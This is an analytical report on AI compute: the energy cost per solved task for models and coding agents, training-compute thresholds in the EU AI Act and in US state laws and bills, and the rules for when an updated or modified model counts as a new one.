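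The formula describes an average over many tasks and doesn't predict what will happen if someone keeps retrying one of them. For example, a model with a 50% success rate may solve half the tasks every time and never solve the other half, no matter how many times it retries them.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, show that a small model can use more energy than a large one. They gave multiple-choice questions to Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. On computer science questions, the small model scored 38% when it answered directly. Reasoning step by step raised its score to 43% but took about 140 times as much energy. The larger model scored 56% without reasoning and used 42% more energy than the small model did when answering directly. The tests ran one request at a time, so the ratios would differ on a busy server.

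A small model that revises its answers can be nearly as accurate as a larger one while using less energy. Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki (2026), in *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI*, had GPT-4.1-mini check and revise its answers to 100 mathematics problems and estimated the energy used per problem. With one call per problem, it answered 44% correctly and used 0.22 Wh. With three calls, it answered 59% correctly and used 0.62 Wh. The larger GPT-4.1 answered 60% correctly with one call and used 0.97 Wh. Further revisions used more energy without significantly improving accuracy.

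The single call used the least energy per correct answer, at 0.50 Wh, compared with 1.05 Wh for the three calls and 1.62 Wh for GPT-4.1. However, it left more than half the problems unsolved. Cost per completed task therefore needs to be combined with a minimum success rate, or it will favour models that complete only the easy tasks.

### What agents use

An agent may call a model dozens of times for one request as it reads files, runs programs and corrects its mistakes. Ruf and colleagues tested three models as coding agents on 45 to 48 real software problems each. The last two columns divide their averages by the success rate:

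| Model | Problems solved | Model calls per task | Energy per task (Wh) | Energy per solved task (Wh) | Price per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.0% | 54 | 2.3 | 9.2 | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 81.2% | 39 | 29.2 | 36 | $0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 24 | 41.7 | 60 | $4.23 |

Counting failures narrows the energy gap between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.3-codex from 13-fold to 4-fold. The price gap is only 24%, likely in part because the price includes the prompt, while the energy estimates count only output tokens. In these tests, prompts made up over 99% of the tokens because the agent sends its growing history back to the model with every call. GPT-4.1-mini made the most calls, so its energy figure may be the most understated.

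Results also depend on how researchers treat unfinished runs. Ruf and colleagues left out three tasks on which Claude timed out. Counting them as failures would lower its success rate to 64.6%, and a full account of energy use would include those runs.

Failed runs can account for most of the energy an AI agent uses. *AgentStop* (2026) ran a coding agent on a model small enough for a laptop. The agent solved 18.8% of problems, and each failed run used about 3.0 Wh, or 3% of a typical laptop battery. It failed about 4.3 times for every success, so it used about 13 Wh on failed runs for each problem it solved.

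Model size does not reliably predict the cost of running a model. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), one model with about 7 billion parameters used 6.4 times as much energy on average as another of about the same size, across the same five tasks and agent designs.

Much of the uncertainty about what agents cost to run comes from text the model has already processed and reads again. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, covering 752 task requests and nearly a billion tokens. About 95% of the tokens were earlier context read from the cache and 0.4% were output, which is about 260 cached tokens read for each token written.

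The researchers estimated the total energy in two ways. EcoLogits, the basis for Ruf and colleagues' estimates, does not account for prompts and gave about 10 kWh, or roughly 13 Wh per task request. An extended version of the July method, which adds the energy for reading the cache, gave about 250 kWh, or roughly 330 Wh per task request.

Nobody has checked either method against a power meter for contexts this long. The July method's tests used 500-token prompts, whereas a typical request here involved about 153,000 cached tokens. The 25-fold gap therefore shows how little anyone outside the AI companies knows about the energy agents use, not that the higher figure is right.

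If reading the cache does take this much energy, users can save some of it by starting each task in a new session. Context grew about fivefold over a working session but only 1.4-fold within a task, so most of it came from earlier tasks. New sessions would have cut the higher estimate by about 60%, assuming the agent didn't have to reread the same files.

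## Laws that use training compute as a threshold

The EU AI Act and recent laws in California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, while the three states set their thresholds at 10²⁶. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million H100-hours, or $14 million at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ would cost ten times as much. None of these laws forbids a developer to exceed its threshold.

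### What each law requires

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Revenue condition | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10²³, as an indication | None | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵, as a presumption | None | The same, plus model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | The same |
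| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | As in California | As in New York, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

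The EU's AI Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold, but 10²³ appears only in the European Commission's guidelines, which don't bind developers or courts. The Commission chose 10²³ because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The figure applies only to models that can generate text, speech, images or video, and a model's actual range of abilities can override it. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

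The example model generates text and took 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, so it almost certainly counts as general-purpose. If its developer releases it free of charge under an open-source licence and publishes the weights, the developer doesn't have to write the technical documentation. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Open models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations don't get this exemption.

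The state laws share most of their definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a common template that began with California. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. The total covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes.

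Every developer of a frontier model in California must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

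Developers have heavier duties if they and their affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

The revenue condition also determines who can be fined. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's penalties are for large developers, and the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* names only large developers. A startup that trained a model with 10²⁶ operations before earning much revenue would have to report incidents, but it could not be fined under these clauses for failing to report them. The EU has no revenue condition, so a small company that passes 10²⁵ operations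 has the same duties as a large one.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does most of the Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The largest addition Illinois makes to the template is an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

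Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models are above the state threshold so far, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 are below the threshold, so they are not frontier models under the state laws, regardless of the company's revenue. Any Claude model above it would bring Anthropic under those laws.

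By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's law. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Changing the definitions, including the compute threshold, requires a new law.

### One developer in the EU procedure

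Suppose the developer of the example model plans a larger dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Pre-training will take 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer expects to use another 0.5 × 10²⁴ for post-training and generating private training data, which brings the total to 9.5 × 10²⁴.

The Commission expects the developer to make this estimate before the large pre-training run begins. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they should know roughly how much computation they will use. A total of 9.5 × 10²⁴ is just under the threshold, so the developer doesn't have to notify anyone yet. But it must keep tracking its actual and planned compute for as long as the model is in development or use.

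After releasing the model, the developer decides to train it on 2 trillion more tokens. This will take 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and raise the total to 1.07 × 10²⁵. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after it knows that the model will pass the threshold, so it can't wait for the extra training to finish. If the original plan had been above 10²⁵, the two weeks could have run out before pre-training started.

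In the notification, the developer reports the total as 1.1 × 10²⁵. The second significant figure is required, but it suggests more precision than the Commission's 30% margin allows.

**Contesting the presumption.** The developer can argue that, despite its training compute, the model doesn't have "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must supply evidence, such as actual or predicted test scores, and the Commission strongly advises adding details of the model's design, size and training data. The Commission doesn't accept good safeguards as an argument, because it regards them as a way to manage systemic risk, which the developer has to do anyway if the model poses such a risk.

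The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The developer in this example might have a reasonable case, because the largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates used almost 90 times as much compute. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so an argument that would have failed in 2024 could succeed today. Strong test scores could still defeat the argument, since compute is only one part of the assessment.

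Contesting the presumption doesn't suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission intends to reject the developer's arguments, it must first send a draft decision and let the developer respond. If it accepts them, the duties for systemic risk end when the developer receives the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, as they might after a large update.

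The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. A developer that passes 10²⁵ FLOP without notifying the Commission risks a fine as well as designation. Because the Commission can depart from the presumption in either direction, the threshold is a starting point, much like the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

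### EU enforcement and the power to change the figure

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order developers to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that these powers apply to companies regardless of where they are headquartered, and that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

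The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a worldwide turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger companies. For a small company, €15 million could be more than it spent on the training run. The Commission must consider the circumstances and may reduce a fine if the developer followed an approved code of practice. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

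Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the EU's AI Act just before enforcement began. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) are later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions, wider permission to process personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. None of these alters the compute thresholds. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) also describes the amendments as keeping the law's main provisions.

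When a company sells a product built on its own model, the amendments give the AI Office sole oversight of that product, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. One office can therefore examine both a developer's training compute and how people use the finished system.

The Commission can change 10²⁵ without amending the AI Act, through a delegated act, a type of regulation that the Act authorises it to adopt. It can add test scores or other indicators in the same way. The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for such changes. The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power. It can change the lower figure of 10²³ more easily, by revising its own guidelines. It already changed that figure once, after a public consultation, when it decided that the small research models among its original examples were unrepresentative.

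A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow, while the standard for high-impact capabilities rises with the most advanced models. If the Commission keeps the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, more developers will cross it with models that are far from the most advanced, and more of them will have grounds to contest the presumption that their models have high-impact capabilities. Raising the threshold would reduce the work of handling these challenges, but it would also remove the presumption from every model between the old and new thresholds at once, including any that deserved attention.

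### The dispute over a federal threshold

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the bill, as described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly examine AI developers and their frontier models. An evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model's release.

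This proposal would use the number of training operations to decide which models its rules covered. Whether to block a covered model would then depend on the harm it could cause, which the proposal defines in almost the same way as California's law.

After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that leading models are near 10²⁷, so the rules would also cover developers of much less capable systems. He also argued that smaller rivals and independent developers would struggle to pay compliance costs that large companies could easily afford.

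Sacks is right that 10²⁵ covers far more than the largest models, but it is less clear how many small companies it would affect. A training run of that size costs about $14 million in chip time, but final runs made up only 10% to 23% of research computing costs at three large AI companies. At that ratio, a developer that reached 10²⁵ would have spent $60 million to $140 million on computing. A well-funded startup could afford this, but an independent developer would probably come under the rules only by modifying someone else's large model, and only if the law counted the original training toward the threshold.

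Epoch AI's highest estimate for any model is 9.4 × 10²⁶, so by its estimates a threshold of 10²⁷ would cover no models. The gap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ therefore isn't enough reason to set the threshold near the top of that range. A revenue condition like California's would address Sacks's concern about startups more directly, because lawmakers could keep a low compute threshold without imposing the most expensive duties on small companies. But it would also exempt a dangerous model if its developer had little revenue.

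The same disagreement has arisen in California. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower the threshold in SB 53 to 10²⁵ and place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy who supports the bill, expects critics to say that it protects the leading companies from competition. He replies that the bill's meaningful restrictions apply only to those companies and would put them at a disadvantage. This answers the objection only if developers just above 10²⁵ have light duties, which Sacks disputes.

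Congress could also override the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it. If Congress passed such a law, the 10²⁶ thresholds could lose their effect soon after New York and Illinois begin to apply them.

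### Capping a developer's research compute

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, was also introduced in California on 7 December and would limit how much computing a developer devotes to research. Its sponsors include the state's attorney general. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the bill's two main restrictions, which would begin on 1 April 2027, in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill because they want to slow AI development, and they have advised one of its sponsors.

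The first restriction caps the share of its computing that a company may use for frontier AI research and development, which includes training models, running experiments and operating AI agents that do research. The second is a waiting period after a model's weights last changed. During that time, the company could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research or improve its training methods. The bill doesn't yet give the cap's percentage or the waiting period's length.

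Both restrictions apply to "very large frontier developers", which are companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The waiting period covers only models above that threshold. From July 2027, California's emergency services office could add other limits on the pace of development or require a minimum amount of computing for safety.

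A cap of this kind restricts how a company divides its computing, even if every model is efficient and none has shown dangerous abilities, so it is neither a compute threshold nor an efficiency limit. It also covers much more work than the other laws count, including failed experiments and exploratory research, which don't add to a model's compute total under the EU's rules.

The waiting period could affect updates more than new models. A developer that changes a model's weights every week would restart the period each time. It could still use the model internally for research, but only a version it had left unchanged for the whole period, which would always be older than the one customers were using.

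**How to measure the share.** Lifland and colleagues warn that the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has 100,000 identical chips and uses half for research and half to serve customers. If it counts the operations the chips could perform at peak speed, research takes 50% of the total. If it counts the operations they actually perform, with 40% utilisation in research and 10% in serving customers, research takes 80%. The company would therefore meet a 60% cap on research only if it used the first method.

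Companies with several kinds of chip have even more ways to lower their reported share. They could give researchers chips that perform fewer operations but have fast memory, which suits research that generates a lot of text. Lifland and colleagues consider this both easy to exploit and unfair to companies with fewer types of chip. A standard method would remove much of this choice. Measuring chip-hours, with fixed weights for different chips, would also be easier to check against cloud companies' records.

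Deciding what counts as research may be harder than counting the operations. The same chips can serve customers and run experiments on the same day, and an AI agent may write code for both a product and a training system. The bill would require companies to report regularly on how they divide their computing. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes these reports as monthly and subject to independent verification. But Lifland and colleagues point out that verification becomes mandatory only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and that the regulator has no power to audit companies in the meantime.

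Lifland and colleagues are most concerned about the 10²⁵ threshold, which they consider too high for this bill, although Sacks considers it too low for federal law. They argue that training methods are improving so quickly that a new model trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁵ operations could be better at research than a larger model that had completed a waiting period of several months. A company could then use the smaller model to avoid the waiting period, and might also avoid the cap. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

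The spending condition has a similar weakness, because only research on models above 10²⁵ counts toward the $1 billion. A company might stay below that amount by moving work to smaller models. Startups would also be free to do AI research with the company's newest models, and the company could later buy or copy the results. Counting the startups' computing toward the company's cap would address this, but the company may not know what its customers use a model for.

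A percentage cap doesn't limit the total amount of research either. Under a 50% cap, a company that adds 50,000 chips to serve customers can add another 50,000 identical chips for research. Companies with many customers could do more research than those with few, and all of them could do more if demand grew. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of the bill but is worried about limits based on a share of compute. An absolute limit would prevent this growth, but it would need regular updates as chips and training methods improved.

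## When an updated model counts as a new one

A compute threshold is easiest to apply when a developer trains a model once and doesn't change it. When someone updates the model, a regulator needs to know whether the result is still the old model, covered by its existing documents and safety tests, or a new one that needs its own. The regulator also needs to know who is responsible, because the company that updates a model may not be the one that trained it.

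The EU's AI Act mentions that developers can modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but doesn't specify how much change that takes. The European Commission addressed this in its July 2025 guidelines, which set one rule for a developer's updates to its own model and another for changes by a different company.

### A developer's own updates

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run. Anything the developer or its contractors later do to the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle, so their updates never create a new model, however large. The developer must keep the documentation current and apply its copyright policy throughout the lifecycle. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess the risks continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

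In an online FAQ, the European Commission says that "for now" it counts every version from the same pre-training run as one model, whatever name it is sold under. Developers often make small changes after release, and sometimes sell a heavily post-trained version of an old model as a new one. The Commission sees no good way yet to separate the changes that matter from those that don't. Outsiders may need unpublished details of the training to tell whether a release is legally new.

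Whether an updated model counts as new affects its deadline. The Commission accepts that a version released today may still benefit from the August 2027 deadline for older models if it was developed from one of them.

All of a developer's own updates count toward the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the example model, updated on 100 billion new tokens a week, would take 37 years to reach it. Full retraining starts a new total because it involves a new pre-training run.

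The European Commission (2025) had proposed a stricter rule in its April 2025 consultation draft. A developer's update to its own model would have created a new model if it used more than about 3 × 10²¹ operations, a third of the threshold the Commission then planned to use for presuming that a model was general-purpose. Each weekly update to the example model takes 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, so its developer would have had to write separate technical documentation and a separate data summary 52 times a year.

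The final rule avoids that paperwork, but it lets a model become much more capable without any new duties for its developer. Suppose a developer uses 10% more compute to turn a model trained with 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations into a reasoning model, much as Epoch AI believes OpenAI did with o1. The new total is 9.9 × 10²⁴, so the duties for systemic risk don't apply unless the Commission designates the model.

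### Changes by another company

The AI Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's range of abilities, how capable it is or the systemic risk it poses. The Commission treats it as a sign of significant change if the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

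If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for an original model that poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for one that doesn't.

When the company trains all the weights of a dense model, the number of parameters cancels out:

**6 × P × new tokens > (6 × P × original tokens) ÷ 3, so new tokens > original tokens ÷ 3**

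For the example model, the limit is 5 trillion tokens. It rises to about 7.5 trillion with small adapters, which need about a third less compute per token. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, and it wanted to treat models equally regardless of size.

The rule treats models differently depending on how much data they have already been trained on. A company that adds 500 billion tokens to a model trained on 1 trillion becomes a provider, but adding the same data to the example model uses only a tenth of the allowance. This difference has some justification, because Liew and Kato found that heavily trained models learn less from further data.

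Ordinary fine-tuning is far below the limit. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

If the original training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is a third of that, 6.7 × 10²⁴, which is about 16,000 times as much as the company used. The company would need to train on about 16 trillion tokens to reach it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

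A company that exceeds the limit usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks, as the original developer had to.

The fallback figures can be much stricter than the rule they replace. A third of the example model's training compute is 2.4 × 10²³, seven times the fallback figure. For GPT-6 Astra, the ratio is 94, based on Epoch AI's estimate. If a developer keeps its training compute secret, companies that build on its models could therefore face extra duties, although an outside estimate might be enough to avoid the fallback.

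Most companies can modify a closed model only through a fine-tuning service that its developer runs. The Commission would decide case by case whether the company or the developer had made the modification. It considers control of the weights, which the developer normally keeps, an important factor.

The Commission doesn't say who has to update the documents after a modification below the limit. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original developer remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make, unless the company that modified the model sells it under its own name. But the AI Act doesn't require that company to tell the developer what it changed, so Orrick suggests putting reporting duties and audit rights into the contract. That is hard for developers of open models, who may not know who has downloaded the weights and may lose their exemption from some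 duties if they attach too many conditions to the licence.

### Whether successive updates add up

Suppose another company takes over the example model and updates it every week. If the updates count together, the company passes the limit in these weeks:

| Weekly update | A third of the original (2.4 × 10²³) | Fallback (3.3 × 10²²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion new tokens | Week 51 | Week 7 |
| The same, plus 100 billion replayed tokens | Week 26 | Week 4 |
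| 100 billion new tokens, small adapters | Week 76 | Week 11 |

If each update counts separately, the company never passes either limit. One update on new data alone uses only 2% of the main allowance.

The guidelines don't settle which reading is right, as Orrick points out. The Commission's wording suggests counting each update separately, because it refers to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular, and spells out a running total for a developer's own model but not for changes by other companies. But compute is only an indication of whether a model has changed significantly, and many small updates can add up to a significant change. Separate counting would also let a company avoid the limit by splitting one large update into several. Adding the updates together therefore seems the better reading, and Orrick advises companies to keep track of their total in case the Commission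 agrees.

The Commission could resolve this when it revises the guidelines. Mayer Brown (2026) says the guidelines were published on 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the original date. That is probably a mistake, but it could mean that a newer version exists.

Adding up each company's updates separately would still miss the total when several companies modify a model in turn. If one company modifies a model using 30% of the original training compute, and a second modifies the result using another 30%, neither passes the one-third threshold, even though the model has had 60% more training.

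The final section on modifications also omits a test that was in the Commission's draft. Under the draft, a company would have taken on the duties for systemic risk if its modification brought the combined total above 10²⁵ operations and it could reasonably know the original figure. The Commission had included this test because nobody would have assessed such a model for systemic risk before. Without it, a modification can bring the total above 10²⁵ while staying below the one-third threshold. For example, if the original took 8.0 × 10²⁴ operations and another company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the modification is only 31% of the original. This can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could still find the change significant, since the one-third figure is not a strict rule.

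### Totals and separate limits outside the EU

California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the same total as the original training run, so a developer gains nothing by splitting an update.

A running total can cross a threshold only once, though, so further training doesn't change the status of a model already above 10²⁶ operations, even if the model becomes far more capable. SB 53 therefore also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model. The law gives no figure for what counts as substantial.

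It is also unclear what happens when a company fine-tunes another developer's frontier model. If the original training run counts toward the second company's total, a few hours of fine-tuning could make that company a frontier developer. It would still avoid the heavier duties if its revenue was below $500 million.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning one of them created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer kept its duties for the modified copy. At $2 per H100-hour, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million, so the compute condition would have been harder to meet than the cost condition.

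Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, proposed much lower limits in a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training runs above 10²³. A lower limit for post-training makes sense in a ban because powerful models already exist, and post-training could make them more capable without another large training run.

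The difficulty is deciding what counts as post-training. An update to the example model on 4 trillion tokens, like the one Apertus received, takes 1.9 × 10²³ operations. This exceeds the limit for post-training but is well within the limit for other training, so the developer would have a reason to call it continued pre-training.

A fixed limit also affects large models much sooner than small ones. A developer can train the example model on about 2.1 trillion more tokens with 10²³ operations, but can train a model with a trillion active parameters on only about 17 billion. California's proposed SB 27 avoids both problems by restarting its waiting period after any change to a model's weights, but this means that trivial changes restart it too.

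### When developers repeat their safety tests

AI companies have to decide for themselves when old safety tests are out of date. Their early policies relied on effective compute, which combines raw training compute with improvements in training methods. If a developer triples its compute and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. OpenAI's framework from the same year set the threshold at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

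Anthropic had trouble following its own testing rules. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. Its policy also called for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish this margin because it couldn't confidently predict what a model with more compute could do.

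The 2024 revision kept the fourfold figure but linked it to results on automated tests in areas of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes no such multiple in its rules for when to assess risks. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

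The new trigger is tied more directly to gains in capability, for which the fourfold rule was a stand-in. But it is harder to enforce, because Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly", so an outsider would struggle to prove that the company should have published an analysis and didn't. The consequences of a test have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It now presents its strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't.

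### A cheap update and an expensive one

A model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train might get either of two updates. One uses 10% of the original training compute (2 × 10²⁵ operations) for reinforcement learning and brings gains like those of o1. The other uses 40% (8 × 10²⁵) to train on data much like the original and barely changes the model's scores. Epoch AI's estimates for o1 make both outcomes plausible.

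| Trigger | Cheap update, large gain | Expensive update, small gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU: update by the model's own developer | Same model | Same model |
| EU: another company uses over a third (6.7 × 10²⁵) | No | Yes |
| SB 53: total above 10²⁶ | Already above | Already above |
| SB 1047: fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| Draft agreement: post-training above 10²³ | Yes | Yes, if it counts as post-training |
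| Fourfold effective compute, judged by test scores | Probably | No |
| Fixed interval | When due | When due |
| Significantly more capable model | Yes | No |

The EU's one-third rule and SB 1047's threshold both miss the cheap update that made the model much more capable, but catch the one that hardly changed it. The draft agreement catches the cheap update only because its limit is so low, and it would have banned the original model anyway.

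Lowering the EU's fraction would help only up to a point. The limit would have to be below 10% to catch the cheap update, and reinforcement learning may bring large gains with far less than 10%. But even at 10%, a company that updated the example model every week would pass the limit in week 16 if the updates counted together, perhaps after adding only recent news.

A relative limit is still fairer to companies that modify models of different sizes, and it reflects how rarely a small amount of similar data changes a heavily trained model. It works least well for the most capable models. A third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so another company could modify it using three times the American states' threshold without reaching the EU's limit.

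An absolute limit would catch that modification. It is also easier to apply, because nobody needs to know how much compute the original model took. But lawmakers have to keep revising the limit as training runs grow, and a low one can be badly suited to routine updates, as the Commission's draft shows.

A cumulative total is the best protection against developers splitting an update into smaller ones, and it suits a threshold that determines which developers have any duties. However, it needs reliable records, which may be hard to get if a model has passed through several companies. It also can't show when a model already above the threshold needs new tests.

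Capability-based triggers handle both updates correctly, but only after someone has tested the model. Automated tests take so little compute that a developer could run them after every weekly update, but expert testing for dangerous abilities costs much more.

It is harder to decide how much change makes a model new. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose judging a modified model by how far its behaviour has changed. A regulator could measure this directly or estimate it from indicators such as compute and the amount of data. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are difficult to set. A developer could also choose tests whose results its update was unlikely to affect, or miss changes in skills it never tested.

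Compute is therefore more useful for deciding who is responsible for a model than for deciding when to test it again. A company can calculate the compute for an update before starting it, so it knows whether it will take on legal duties, but it learns about any gain in capability only afterwards. A developer could run cheap automated tests after every update and start a full assessment when the scores rise noticeably. It would also need to reassess the model at a fixed interval, like the one Anthropic has kept, because new tools and better prompts can make a model more capable without any training.

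## Whether training compute identifies the most capable models

A compute threshold is useful only if the models above it are the ones that need attention. When lawmakers set thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, the most capable models generally had the largest training runs. Since then, developers have found ways to reach the same abilities with less training compute, and users can get better answers by letting a model run longer on each question. Both changes make it more likely that a threshold will miss a highly capable model.

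### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's training compute and its loss, or average error in predicting text. More compute brings lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to be better at other tasks. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Using less compute to evade a threshold generally produces a weaker model, which discourages developers from doing it.

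A training compute threshold used as a first filter doesn't have to rank models correctly. If it flags a model unnecessarily, the developer has to do an assessment that wasn't needed. Missing a highly capable model is more serious, because nobody may examine that model at all.

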